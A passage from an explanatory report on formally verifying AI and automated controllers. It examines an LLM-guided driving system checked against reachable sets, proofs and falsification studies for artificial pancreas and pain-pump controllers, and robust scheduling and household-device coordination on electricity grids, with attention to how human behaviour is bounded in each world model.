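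*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) presents a system close to the guaranteed-safe design. The system, SanDRA, describes the traffic to a language model in words and asks for three manoeuvres, ranked from best to worst. Each combines a change of speed with a choice of lane, for example "decelerate and follow the lane". SanDRA translates the top-ranked manoeuvre into a logical formula and computes every position the car could reach while carrying it out and avoiding the places that other road users might occupy. If no such position remains at some moment, the manoeuvre fails and SanDRA tries the next one. If all three fail, the car uses its fallback plan.

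In one example, the car approached a junction at 7.7 metres per second, and the researchers told the language model, GPT-4o, to "drive faster". Its two top-ranked manoeuvres moved the car into the right-hand lane, and both failed because they would have led to a collision. The third, slowing down in the same lane, passed the check against the full sets but failed when Lin and colleagues added German traffic rules, because the car was already too close to the vehicle in front to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly. The fallback plan then stopped the car.

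The researchers next tested SanDRA on 800 urban scenes from recorded traffic. On average, at least one of GPT-4o's three suggestions was safe in 99.8 percent of scenes. The program checked the suggestions against what the other drivers actually did, not against everything they might have done, so this result is weaker evidence for the guarantee than it seems.

Lin and colleagues ran a better test on a simulated motorway, comparing SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier driving system based on a language model without formal verification. The three settings were four lanes with lighter traffic, four lanes with denser traffic, and five lanes with denser traffic. Each method had 30 six-second runs per setting. One version of SanDRA predicted a single likely path for each vehicle, and another used the full sets. They tested both versions with and without traffic rules for the car itself. Each cell in the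 table gives three values, one for each setting in the order above.

| Method | Runs without a collision | Average distance in completed runs | Share of time in fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93%, 53%, 77% | 117, 95, 102 m | None available |
| SanDRA, likely paths | 83%, 73%, 83% | 114, 94, 99 m | 7%, 7%, 7% |
| SanDRA, likely paths and traffic rules | 100%, 97%, 100% | 84, 68, 73 m | 25%, 25%, 26% |
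| SanDRA, full sets | 100%, 100%, 100% | 114, 89, 86 m | 4%, 7%, 8% |
| SanDRA, full sets and traffic rules | 100%, 100%, 100% | 86, 70, 72 m | 26%, 27%, 26% |

Only the full sets prevented every collision. They reduced the distance by 2 to 16 percent compared with DiLu, whose average leaves out the runs in which it crashed. That is a modest loss given the guarantee. Adding the traffic rules reduced the distance by a further 16 to 25 percent. Lin and colleagues explain that most runs began with the car too close to the one in front, so it had to brake hard for the first few steps to restore the legal gap. In this trial, the rules for the car therefore caused more of the over-caution than the set of behaviours for other drivers.

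The result is encouraging for motorways but inconclusive for other roads. The full sets extended only 1.6 seconds ahead, and the area they cover grows quickly with time. The other road users were all vehicles, with no pedestrians, and their simulated drivers followed a standard traffic model, so none behaved in extreme ways. Ten starting situations, each repeated three times, are too few to reveal rare failures.

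The guarantee depends little on the language model, since checking all 12 possible manoeuvres without its advice was faster than asking for it. GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds on average to answer, which is far too long for a moving car, but a smaller local model took 0.7 seconds. The safety check took 0.03 seconds.

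## Verification studies in medicine

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that most cells need to take up glucose. An automated delivery system, or artificial pancreas, combines a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump, and a program that adjusts the dose every few minutes. Because the pump acts inside the body, the system's world model needs a more detailed account of a person than a self-driving car's, which can treat a pedestrian as an obstacle with a top speed because the car only has to stay out of her way. The delivery system's model has to describe how a patient's blood glucose responds to a dose, and also what she eats, what she forgets and what she enters into the device.

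The safety specification for an artificial pancreas is easy to write. Blood glucose should stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Below 70, the patient risks seizures, coma or death. Long periods above 180 damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Meeting the specification is hard because the pump can add insulin but can't remove it. Kushner, Bequette and colleagues (2019), in *Models, Devices, Properties, and Verification of Artificial Pancreas Systems*, compare the pump to a car with a sticky accelerator and no brakes. Insulin's effect peaks about 75 minutes after it reaches the blood, and the insulin stays in the body for three to five hours.

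### From three equations to 300 simulated patients

Richard Bergman proposed the simplest widely used model in 1979. Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, use it in this form, where each line gives a change per minute:

change in G = −S·G − X·(G + G₀) + D

change in X = −k₁·X + k₂·I

change in I = −n·(I + I₀) + u/V

G is the patient's glucose above her resting level G₀, I is the insulin in her blood above its resting level I₀, and X is the strength of insulin's action in her tissues. D, the glucose that arrives from meals, represents her behaviour. The constants describe her body, such as k₂, which is larger in people who are more sensitive to insulin. The program controls only u, the pump rate, and V converts that rate into a concentration.

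In these equations, insulin enters the blood directly, whereas a real pump delivers it under the skin. With Singh and colleagues' average values, the effect of a dose peaks after about 19 minutes instead of 75, so the model makes the hardest part of the problem look easier than it is.

The Dalla Man model of 2006 is more detailed, with 10 variables and nearly 40 constants for each patient. It covers the stomach, liver, kidneys and the tissue under the skin. The UVA/Padova simulator runs this model for 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, a 2026 review, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted the simulator in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of insulin control programs.

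The simulator's developers drew the virtual patients at random from a distribution of the model's constants. Testing a controller successfully on all 300 therefore does not prove it safe for patients whose constants fall between those tested. If the controller were dangerous for one real patient in a thousand, 300 random draws would miss every such patient 74 percent of the time, even with a perfectly accurate distribution.

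The early versions were also wrong in important ways. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* reports that the 2008 simulator underestimated low blood glucose, the more dangerous of the two harms, and that its developers corrected this in 2013. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that until a 2017 version, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner, although real patients' sensitivity to insulin changes during the day. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good performance in simulation doesn't guarantee good performance in patients.

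Fitting the model to one real person is harder still. Kushner and colleagues count 27 free constants, some of which doctors can measure only with radioactive tracers. They describe an alternative that uses a patient's own sensor and pump records to predict a range for her future glucose. It combines five simpler models, each with a range that should contain the true value 99 percent of the time, and keeps only the overlap, which should contain the true value at least 95 percent of the time. This gives a behaviour set for a body from data that patients already collect. But if each hourly prediction held 95 percent of the time and errors were independent, all twelve predictions in a night would hold on only 54 percent of nights. The model also leaves out meals and exercise.

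### Searching for the worst night

Trials on virtual patients usually fix the meals and vary the bodies. *Towards a Verified Artificial Pancreas* (Cameron, Fainekos and colleagues, 2015) instead fixed the body and searched for the evening behaviour that would harm the patient most overnight. *Formal verification of Artificial Pancreas* (Kumar, 2016) applied the same method to the actual software of a controller whose earlier version had been through clinical trials. The table gives the ranges these studies allowed.

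| What can vary | Cameron and colleagues | Kumar |
|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate at dinner | 50–150 g | 60–150 g |
| Carbohydrate in a later snack | 0–40 g | 0–60 g |
| Timing of the patient's own insulin dose | Up to 15 minutes before or after the meal | Up to 20 minutes before or after |
| Size of that dose, per gram of carbohydrate | 0–0.01 units | 0.05–0.2 units |
| Sensor error at each reading | Up to 20 mg/dL either way | Up to 20 mg/dL either way |

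The tool S-TaLiRo simulates a night and measures how close the patient's glucose came to breaking a rule. If the rule is "never below 70" and the lowest glucose was 75, the margin is 5. The tool then changes the meals, doses and sensor errors to try to shrink the margin. A negative margin means the rule was broken.

Cameron and colleagues checked six rules and found violations of three. Within five seconds, their tool found a night on which glucose reached 472, above the limit of 350. It also found a night with more than three hours above 240, and one on which the pump delivered insulin although glucose was already below 90. The tool spent about an hour on each of the other three rules and found no night with glucose below 70, no night with a long spell at or below 70, and no morning with glucose above 200. The lowest glucose it found when testing the first of these three rules was 75.

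Failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove safety, and the set of behaviours searched here weakens the evidence further. With the dose range that Cameron and colleagues give, a patient who eats 150 grams of carbohydrate takes at most 1.5 units of insulin. With Kumar's range, she takes between 7.5 and 30. If the smaller figures are right, the search included patients who skip their dose, since the range starts at zero, but none who take too much, which is the obvious cause of low glucose.

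Kumar found violations of eight of the ten rules. On some simulated nights, the pump resumed insulin while glucose was below 70. On another, glucose fell dangerously low with the automatic controller, although the same patient with the same meals would have stayed above 80 without it. A causal definition of harm requires this kind of comparison with an alternative. A simulator can make the comparison exactly because it can repeat the same night with and without the controller, which is impossible with a real patient.

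Most of these violations depend on sensor errors. The tool can choose about 120 errors independently, so it can make a steady glucose of 65 look like 45 and then 85 five minutes later, which makes the controller predict a rise. Real sensor errors tend to persist from one reading to the next, so many of these nights may be impossible, and Kumar recommends more realistic limits on the noise. The night on which glucose stayed above 300 for more than three hours is more convincing, because it was partly caused by the patient taking too little insulin for dinner. *Model-based falsification of an artificial pancreas control system* (Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues, 2017), the published version of the work, uses the violations to propose changes to the software, so the search was useful even though it cannot prove the software safe.

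### Proofs for every dinner in a range

In *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model*, Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2017) moved from search to proof. Their modeled patient eats one dinner containing 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate, then nothing for 12 hours. The patient's glucose starts anywhere from 120 to 160 mg/dL, and each sensor reading can be off by up to 10 mg/dL. The controller is a simple benchmark that switches between five fixed pump rates as glucose crosses certain thresholds.

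The method resembles the Munich group's prediction of every place a pedestrian could reach, except that it tracks glucose and insulin levels instead of positions. For each five-minute step, the program computes a set that contains every state the body could be in. It then checks which thresholds the sensor's glucose reading might have crossed. If two pump rates are possible, the program follows both, then later merges the branches into one larger set to limit their number. Analyzing one night takes 144 steps and four or five minutes of computing.

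| Rule | Lower pump rates | Higher pump rates |
|---|---|---|
| Never below 70 | Proved | Proved |
| Never above 300 | Not proved | Proved |
| Between 70 and 180 in the last two hours | Failed | Failed |

With the lower rates, no individual simulation went above 300, so the failure to prove that rule may come from the over-approximation rather than the controller.

The proof covers every dinner in the range and every pattern of sensor error, which no number of simulations could do. But it applies to only one patient, modeled with one published set of constants, who doesn't snack, exercise or take insulin manually. Chen and colleagues also replaced the equations for digestion with fitted curves and did not add the fitting error to their sets. They argue that the original equations only approximate laboratory data anyway. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but for a real device the sets would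 have to include the error.

According to Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, a 2015 study by Sanjian Chen, Insup Lee and colleagues proved a controller for use during surgery safe for patients with a range of body characteristics, but left out meals and sensor noise.

Singh and colleagues combine the two kinds of variation. Each of the body's constants can lie anywhere within known limits, and so can the glucose from meals, which the patient never announces. Their theorem is that glucose then stays between 70 and 180 forever, for every such patient and pattern of meals. In three-day simulations, glucose stayed in this range in all 300 runs with varied bodies and meals. It also stayed in range for a patient three times as sensitive to insulin as the average, for whom one rival controller left glucose below 70 for 35 percent of the time.

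The theorem applies only if six inequalities hold, and the average values in the paper suggest that ordinary meals violate at least one of them. At the lower limit of 70, the patient's glucose is 10 below her resting level of 80, and her body raises it by 0.028 × 10 = 0.28 mg/dL per minute. Any leftover insulin action, multiplied by 70, must be smaller than that, so it must be below 0.004. A second inequality then limits changes in the controller's target for insulin action to 0.025 × 0.004 = 0.0001 per minute. To hold glucose at 180 against a meal that adds 3 mg/dL per minute, the target has to reach at least 3/180, or about 0.017. The target rises from zero to that level as glucose climbs from 125 to 180, so the climb would have to take nearly three hours. Kumar puts the fastest realistic change in glucose at about 5 mg/dL per minute, and at that rate the climb would take 11 minutes. The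 simulations are good evidence for the controller, but they don't show that the proof applies to ordinary meals.

The theorem also requires firm limits on the error in estimating the patient's state, and Singh and colleagues use three standard deviations. If the errors were normally distributed and the sensor took a reading every five minutes, the error would exceed this limit about once a day.

They then tested the controller on a more detailed simulator with 13 variables. Six virtual patients spent 99.7 percent of the time in range with no meals and 93.4 percent with three meals a day. With meals, glucose was above 180 for about an hour and a half a day, which the theorem for the smaller model had ruled out. No patient's glucose fell below 70, and the time in range was still far above the clinical target of 70 percent. The device might be very good even though the guarantee didn't hold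 in the more detailed simulator.

### When "never" is too much to ask

Kushner and colleagues doubt that any current algorithm could keep every patient's glucose in range at all times, because a large meal or hard exercise can change glucose faster than insulin acts. They want each specification to come with a usage scenario that limits what the patient does. They mention a small trial of one controller in which glucose after meals averaged 141 when patients announced the meal to the device and 198 when they didn't. A scenario in which patients announce their meals therefore depends heavily on their behavior. Kushner and colleagues add that a new device can change how people eat and exercise, and that nobody yet knows how to model this.

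Another option is to relax the rule. *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2019) requires only a 95 percent chance that glucose stays within safe limits for a day. None of the controllers it generated met that standard with certainty. The best had an estimated probability between 94.2 and 99.2 percent. Many people would find a one-in-twenty daily chance of unsafe glucose levels too high for a device they wear all year.

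*Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) lets run-time monitors add up time, which is closer to how doctors set targets. If a rule allows at most one hour a day with glucose below 70 mg/dL, the monitor can report after 23 hours without a low reading that the day will comply, because too little time remains to break the rule. The paper tests the method on 100 simulated glucose records with different meals and doses.

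Safety checks matter more when the controller is learned. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, from January 2026, combines reinforcement learning with a limiter on the dose, much as a guaranteed-safe system would check an AI's plan. The evidence comes from tests on ten simulated adults and ten simulated children in a version of the UVA/Padova simulator, so it can't show the effects of anything the simulator leaves out.

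### A relative at the pain pump

With patient-controlled pain relief, a patient recovering from an operation presses a button to make a pump deliver a small dose of morphine or a similar drug into a vein. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* dates the practice to 1971 and explains that patient control is meant to improve pain relief and reduce the risk of overdose. It protects against overdose partly because a patient who has had too much becomes drowsy and stops pressing. A relative who sees the patient wince in her sleep and presses the button for her removes that protection.

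An invented example shows how much the drug level can depend on who presses the pump's button. Suppose each press gives 1 mg, the pump then ignores the button for ten minutes, and half the drug leaves the body every two hours. The patient falls asleep and stops pressing once she has 5 mg in her body. If only she presses, the amount never rises above 6 mg. If her husband presses at every opportunity, it reaches about 9 mg after two hours and 13 mg after four.

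The verifier can cover this without modeling how a husband behaves. It can assume that anyone may press the button at any moment and rely only on the lockout, the time during which the pump ignores presses. But a lockout that keeps the amount below 8 mg for every pattern of presses has to last about 24 minutes. A patient in severe pain could then get only 2.5 mg an hour instead of 6 mg.

Measuring the patient is one way to avoid this trade-off. Miroslav Pajic, David Arney, Insup Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Model-driven safety analysis of closed-loop medical systems*, studied a pump that a supervising program stops when the patient's vital signs deteriorate. They combined simulations of a detailed patient model with an exhaustive check of a simpler model that keeps only the timing. The researchers had to prove that the system reacts soon enough. If a patient's oxygen takes at least five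 minutes to fall from the alarm level to a dangerous one, the sensor, network and pump must together react in less time than that, leaving enough time for drug already in the body to take effect. This safety argument doesn't depend on who pressed the button. The design also covers network failures, when the order to stop might never arrive.

*A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia* describes a similar hospital pump. If the patient's oxygen or pulse crosses a safety threshold, the pump pauses, then restarts with a longer lockout. While her vital signs are normal, the pump can also shorten the lockout to match her need for pain relief. If the pump estimates that need from button presses, a relative could shorten the lockout by pressing the button, and the patient's safety would depend entirely on the sensor.

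Staff and patients also control these pumps in ways a model can easily miss. *Analgesia quality index improves the quality of postoperative pain management* covers 14,747 patients and reports that nurses sometimes clamped the tube when a patient was nauseous or too sedated, and that patients clamped it themselves. A model in which only the pump controls the flow leaves out the clamp. Blocked tubes caused about 90 percent of the alarms in that study, so a nurse who hears an alarm has good reason to expect a kinked tube. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* notes that a pump's alarm usually works only if a clinician is close enough to hear it and deal with the problem.

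That review suggests a fixed infusion rate, with loud alarms, as a fallback for automatic blood-pressure control, where suddenly stopping the drug could be dangerous. For a patient who has had too much morphine, the right fallback would be to stop the infusion, so designers have to choose the fallback for each drug.

### Generating human error

The husband presses the button on purpose, but nurses and patients also make slips. Matthew Bolton and Ellen Bass developed a way to generate such slips automatically. An analyst writes the task as a formal procedure, and the simulated person may depart from it up to K times, for example by omitting a step, repeating one or doing two in the wrong order. A model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, then combines each faulty version with a model of the device and searches for sequences of events that lead to harm.

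Suppose a nurse sets up a pain pump in five steps: enter the drug's concentration, enter the dose, enter the lockout, check the display, and press start. In a single slip, the nurse could omit or repeat any step, or swap two adjacent steps, which makes 14 possibilities. Two slips give up to 196 combinations and three give up to 2,744, before counting the states of the pump and the patient. Because of this growth, analysts usually have to keep K, the maximum number of slips, small.

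Even a check with K = 1 can reveal a serious flaw. If the last syringe held 1 mg per millilitre and the new one holds 5, a nurse who omits the first step leaves the pump set to the old concentration, and every press delivers 5 mg instead of 1. The designers could make the pump refuse to start until someone has entered a concentration for the new syringe. This overdose would then require a different mistake, such as typing the wrong number, which is not one of the three kinds of slip in this example.

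A major advantage of the method is that nobody has to estimate how often nurses make mistakes. But a proof that covers one slip doesn't cover two, and a tired nurse is likely to make several on the same shift. The method also generates only departures from a written procedure, and the husband has no procedure to follow, so the analyst has to think of him separately. The insulin studies instead set a range for each dose and its timing, so every dose of the night can be wrong at once, but each only within its range.

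### Could a model of the body certify a drug?

Joar Skalse, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, hopes for a detailed model of the body that could be used to check AI systems that design drugs, even if those systems knew many things the model left out. He acknowledges that no such model exists and that today's methods couldn't reason with one at a useful scale.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds thinks biology is far from being able to support formal proofs of safety for humans. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he responds to a related proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who want machines that make DNA to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. He says this amounts to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He argues that biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and that a proof would also require quantum chemistry.

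The insulin studies support a modest version of Skalse's hope. They show that engineers can prove useful facts about a body when doctors know which quantity matters, can measure it every few minutes and have decades of data on it. Recent work extends such proofs to a wider range of bodies and meals, but not to unknown mechanisms. A drug can damage the liver or the heart in a way that nobody has described, and widening the ranges in a behaviour set doesn't add a missing variable. A proof that a drug never pushes glucose below 70 mg/dL would be valuable, but it wouldn't rule out that kind of damage.

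Hatfield-Dodds has the better argument about a general certificate of harmlessness, although his thousand years is a figure of speech and AI could shorten the wait considerably. Faster proof-writing doesn't provide the missing facts, which have to come from experiments on cells, animals and people.

ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists clinical trials among the possible applications in its second funding call, alongside energy and telecommunication networks. The call's summary doesn't specify how a project should represent a patient. A system that planned a trial would need to represent the patient in both of the roles in this section, as a body that responds to the drug and as a person who may skip doses, take other medicines or drop out. A biopharmaceutical project that only controlled a factory could leave the patient out and use limits on the drug's purity and strength instead.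 Its world model would be much easier to verify, but the proof would protect patients only as far as those limits do.

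## Verification studies in electricity supply

Models of an electricity grid usually represent people only by the power they draw. Someone who is cooking, charging a car or running a ventilator appears only as part of the demand at a substation. This is enough for calculating currents, because a line heats up the same way whatever its customers use the power for. It works less well when many customers change their habits at once, or when losing power is far more dangerous for some than for others.

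### A budget for demand

Grid operators decide a day ahead which power stations to start, since a large one can need hours to warm up. The traditional method is to schedule for the forecast demand and add a reserve. Robust scheduling replaces the forecast with a set of possible demands. Suppose a region has N areas. Area i has a forecast demand dᵢ, and its real demand can differ from that by up to rᵢ. Write zᵢ for the deviation as a share of the range, so that

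demand in area i = dᵢ + rᵢzᵢ, with zᵢ between −1 and 1

A budget Γ then limits how far the areas can deviate in total:

|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_N| ≤ Γ

If Γ is zero, the set contains only the forecast. If Γ equals N, every area can be at its extreme at once. If Γ is 30, the set allows 30 areas at their extremes, or 60 areas halfway to their extremes, with the rest on forecast. Unlike a credal set, this set contains demands and assigns them no probabilities.

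If 100 areas each have a forecast of 100 MW, with a range of 20 MW either way, the operator has to prepare for 12,000 MW without a budget. With a budget of 30, the highest total is 10,600 MW, which requires fewer power stations.

The usual justification for the smaller figure is that areas rarely all deviate in the same direction. If the deviations are independent and average zero, a standard inequality from probability theory (Hoeffding's) gives

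P(total demand exceeds the planned maximum) ≤ exp(−Γ²/2N)

which is about 1.1 percent here. But a cold evening raises demand in every area together, and then the total can reach 12,000 MW. The inequality doesn't apply to that evening, because the deviations are no longer independent. So although the budget looks like a statement about how much power people use, it is mostly an assumption about how far they act together.

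### New England and after

Dimitris Bertsimas, Eugene Litvinov and colleagues developed an early and influential version of this method in *Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Security Constrained Unit Commitment Problem* (2013). "Unit commitment" is the engineers' name for deciding which power stations to start. Their program solves

minimise over schedules: start-up cost + (maximum over demands in the set of the cheapest way to meet that demand)

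The operator decides twice, once before demand is known and once after, when the running stations can still raise or lower their output. The program computes a schedule, searches the set of possible demands for the one that would make that schedule most expensive, adds it to a list, and looks for a better schedule. It stops when the search finds no worse demand. High demand in one area and low demand in the next can overload the line between them, so the highest demand isn't always the worst.

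Finding the worst demand is itself hard. The paper's search method can stop at a demand that is worse than similar ones but not the worst in the set, so the result is strong evidence about the set but not a proof.

Bertsimas and colleagues tested the method on the power system run by ISO New England, the regional grid operator, and compared it with the traditional reserve under randomly generated demand. The robust schedules cost less on average, varied less in cost between samples, and were less sensitive to the probability distribution used to generate demand. This is good evidence that worst-case planning need not be wasteful. The comparison doesn't test whether real customers' demand stays within the set, because the researchers generated the demand themselves.

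ISO New England, three of whose staff co-wrote the paper, reports sizable savings in an account published by ESIG, an association of grid specialists. It says it is also using the method in its "Do Not Exceed" work. A Do Not Exceed limit is the most power a wind farm may feed in without endangering the grid, so the uncertainty in that application comes mainly from the weather.

More recent projects add AI, again mostly on the supply side. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) and Tapestry, a project at Alphabet's innovation lab X, are developing a program called the Grand Optimiser. It is meant to improve the instructions that the control room sends to power stations, wind farms and batteries. An EU project, described in CORDIS's *Verified physics-aware machine learning to transform non-linear power system stability and optimization*, is building tools to make AI trustworthy enough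 for power systems. Its second reporting period ran to April 2025. A proof about a neural network in a grid normally covers a stated range of inputs, including demand, so households affect the proof only through the range of demand that somebody chose for them.

### Two thousand chargers on one feeder

The range is hardest to choose close to people's homes, where there are few customers to average over. Suppose a feeder, the cable that supplies a neighbourhood, can carry 10 MW and serves 2,000 homes, each with a 7 kW car charger. If the homes use no other electricity, the feeder can supply 1,428 chargers at once, or 71 percent of them.

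On past nights, no more than 60 percent of the feeder's chargers were in use at once. The AI that manages the feeder plans to cut the price at one in the morning to use cheap wind power. Suppose 90 percent of owners have set their chargers to start when the price falls.

| Situation | Chargers in use | Load | Within 10 MW? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone charges at once | 2,000 | 14 MW | No |
| At most 60 percent, as on past nights | 1,200 | 8.4 MW | Yes |
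| Price cut for every home, 90 percent respond | 1,800 | 12.6 MW | No |
| Price cut for a third of the homes | 1,400 | 9.8 MW | Yes |

If the verifier uses the 60 percent limit, it approves the price cut, and the feeder overloads. As in the tablet example, the records are accurate, but they describe people who had not yet received the AI's signal.

The world model has to make the limit depend on the AI's action, with 60 percent for no price cut and 90 percent for a price cut. The verifier can then reject the plan and search for a milder version. If a share f of the homes gets the lower price, the share charging is at most 0.6 + 0.3f, which does not exceed 0.714 as long as f is at most 38 percent, so the last row passes. The AI could offer the lower price to one third of the homes at a time if each group's demand falls back before the next group's turn.

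This repair relies on an estimate of how owners respond to a price, and the AI might try prices that nobody has tested. A power cap built into the chargers works without that estimate. If every charger on the feeder drops to 5 kW when the line is busy, 2,000 of them draw at most 10 MW, however their owners behave. Charging at the capped rate takes 40 percent longer.

### The British rule on random delays

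British law already requires chargers to have a limit of this general kind. BEIS, then the energy department, warns in its 2021 impact assessment for the UK government's *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* that many chargers may start or stop together, for example when the price drops, making it harder to balance supply and demand. Regulation 11 therefore requires a charger to wait a random time of up to ten minutes before it starts charging or changes its rate. The charger must also be able to support delays of up to 30 minutes, and the maximum delay must be remotely adjustable.

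If a million 7 kW chargers across the country started in the same second, demand would jump by 7,000 MW. If their starts were spread over ten minutes, demand would rise by about 700 MW a minute, giving power stations and batteries some time to respond.

The delay gives the feeder only limited protection. After the price cut, about three cars start charging every second, and the load passes 10 MW after roughly eight minutes. BEIS assumes that an average driver uses around 2,000 kWh a year. Someone who charges every night would therefore need 5.5 kWh each time, which takes 47 minutes at 7 kW. So even with the longest delay of 30 minutes, the last car starts before the first has finished, and the load still reaches 12.6 MW.

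The rule therefore limits how fast the load rises but not how high it goes. Delay alone would protect this feeder only if the starts were spread over about an hour, so that about 1,410 cars were charging at any moment. The ten-minute delay does, however, leave eight minutes in which a run-time monitor could notice the rise and a fallback plan could slow the chargers down.

The same regulations also make owners more likely to charge at the same time. Chargers come with preset charging hours outside the weekday peaks, defined as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. Owners may change these hours, but 10 p.m. is an obvious start time for a manufacturer to choose.

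They can also cancel the delay. The rule was meant to let owners in a hurry do this for one charging session, but according to the UK government's consultation *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), some in the industry took it to mean that users could switch the delay off permanently. A model based on the regulation would have assumed a delay that many chargers might no longer have. The draft *Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* would restore the delay the next time the owner uses the charger, and would extend the rule to home batteries and electric heating.

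In its *SSES ESA Consultation Response Covering Letter*, the trade body BEAMA reports strong support among heating manufacturers for exempting heating appliances from random delays. BEAMA argues that these appliances are on nearly all the time, so the delays could interrupt them constantly and would probably make homes less comfortable.

Power cuts create another common signal, because thousands of appliances may start at once when supply returns. The government's consultation proposes good-practice recommendations for this case. These would not be binding at first, but the government intends to turn them into requirements later.

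The most important detail for an AI controller is that the draft exempts appliances from the random delay while a company is controlling them directly. Such a company can also adjust the length of the delay. The government plans to put the duty to protect the grid into these companies' licences instead. The chargers therefore spread out their starts if the AI on the feeder only publishes a price, but not if it switches them on itself, in which case the plan that the verifier checks has to stagger the starts.

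### SAGEflex, ARIA's project on household devices

ARIA used grid balancing as an example from the beginning. Its *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) notes that balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/23, so even small improvements could save a great deal. In April 2025 the University of Oxford (2025) announced SAGEflex, an ARIA-funded project led by Thomas Morstyn, who works on power systems, and Jakob Foerster, who works on machine learning.

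SAGEflex covers devices at the "grid edge", such as chargers, heat pumps and batteries in or near homes. It uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many programs learn to coordinate. According to the Power Systems Architecture Lab's *ARIA SAGEflex*, this method can handle very many devices but offers no safety guarantees, which keeps grid operators from adopting it. The lab cites an estimate that flexible demand could save 270 billion dollars in network reinforcement worldwide by 2040. The project's first objective is to produce a graded series of test problems.

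The project's stated aims are about devices and the confidence of grid operators. It is still unclear how its test problems represent the devices' owners, so the project can't yet serve as evidence for any particular way of modelling consumers.

When a program decides when a car charges, a model of the owner might need to include only a few choices: when to plug in, when the car must be ready, and whether to override the program. The 2021 regulations give owners a right to override, so a behaviour set that left out that choice would be wrong. These choices are much easier to list than everything a household might do with electricity. But a verifier would have to examine the programs together, because even if owners behave differently, two thousand programs trained on the same prices might all learn to charge at one in the morning.

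Ammann doubts that anyone could directly prove that a neural network controlling a power grid keeps it stable. She favours neural certificates, which are compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check, and whose existence implies that the desired property holds. A certificate could make the proof manageable on a feeder with thousands of devices, but it would still rely on the world model for the limits on what the devices' owners do.

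### What an hour without power counts for

If the supply does fail, grid studies usually measure the harm in money:

harm = energy not supplied × value of lost load

The value of lost load is the estimated cost to customers of each unit of electricity they wanted and didn't get. Economists often derive it from surveys of what people would pay to avoid a power cut or accept as compensation for one. Planners deciding how much capacity a country should build can use this single figure to weigh the risk of a cut against the cost of another power station.

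A value per kilowatt-hour is much less suitable for deciding whose power to restore first. In an invented example, the value is £10 per kilowatt-hour and two streets, each with 100 homes, have lost power. Each home would use half a kilowatt. The first street also has 50 cars to charge, and the second has a resident who depends on an oxygen machine that draws 0.35 kW. A repair crew can reconnect one street now and the other in two hours.

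| Street left waiting | Energy not supplied | Counted harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cars charging | 800 kWh | £8,000 |
| One oxygen machine | 100 kWh | £1,000 |

The planner reconnects the cars first. The formula weights people by the electricity they use, and a machine that keeps someone alive can use very little, so the oxygen machine adds £7 to the total.

The formula also treats every hour without power alike, so eight separate one-hour cuts count the same as one eight-hour cut. Someone with four hours of bottled oxygen can get through the short cuts but perhaps not the long one. A patient on home dialysis may be able to put off a session until the evening but not until next week, so the dangerous length of a cut differs between patients.

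Some of the harm occurs without a power cut. *Risk-Aware Security-Constrained Unit Commitment* (Bienstock, Dvorkin and colleagues, 2023) addresses consumers' exposure to volatile real-time costs. Citizens Advice, a British charity that responded to the government's consultation, draws attention to people who need predictable warmth, struggle with complicated apps, or can't easily change their routines. It considers the official assumptions about how readily consumers will take part to be optimistic. If a plan moves everyone's heating by an hour, a frail person in a cold flat may be worse off even if the energy not supplied is zero.

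Priority lists restore some of this information. In Britain, network companies keep a Priority Services Register of customers who need extra help, including those who rely on medical equipment at home. A planner could use such a list to give registered homes a higher value of lost load. In the example, the crew would reconnect the second street first only if the resident's electricity were valued at about £10,000 per kilowatt-hour or more, a thousand times the normal value. If 100 cars were charging in the other street instead of 50, that value would have to double. No fixed value is safe, because the value needed depends on how much electricity the other street is using.

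A limit for each person avoids this problem:

P(home j is without power for longer than its backup lasts) ≤ ε for every registered home j

No number of waiting cars can outweigh it. It adds only a few variables to the world model, such as the charge left in each registered home's battery. With that variable, the verifier would also reject the repeated 29-minute cuts in the earlier example.

The limit may be impossible to meet by switching alone. A network company often has to disconnect a whole feeder, and it can't keep one house supplied while the other 1,999 are cut off. A larger battery in the patient's home would make the limit achievable and would also protect her during unplanned outages.

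The register may also miss a patient who has just come home from hospital, or one who has never heard of it. In a long power cut in freezing weather, as in Texas in 2021, people without medical equipment are in danger too, and a specification that protects only registered homes would leave them out.

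## Measurements: do people stay inside the assumed bounds?

Every proof described so far holds only while people stay within limits that somebody chose, such as 0.6 m/s² for a pedestrian's acceleration or 60 percent of the chargers on a feeder. Researchers can test a limit by recording what people do and counting how often they exceed it. They also have to report how wide the limit is, because if it allows a pedestrian to be anywhere in the street, no pedestrian will exceed it, but the car can never safely move.

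### Sets learned from drivers and pedestrians

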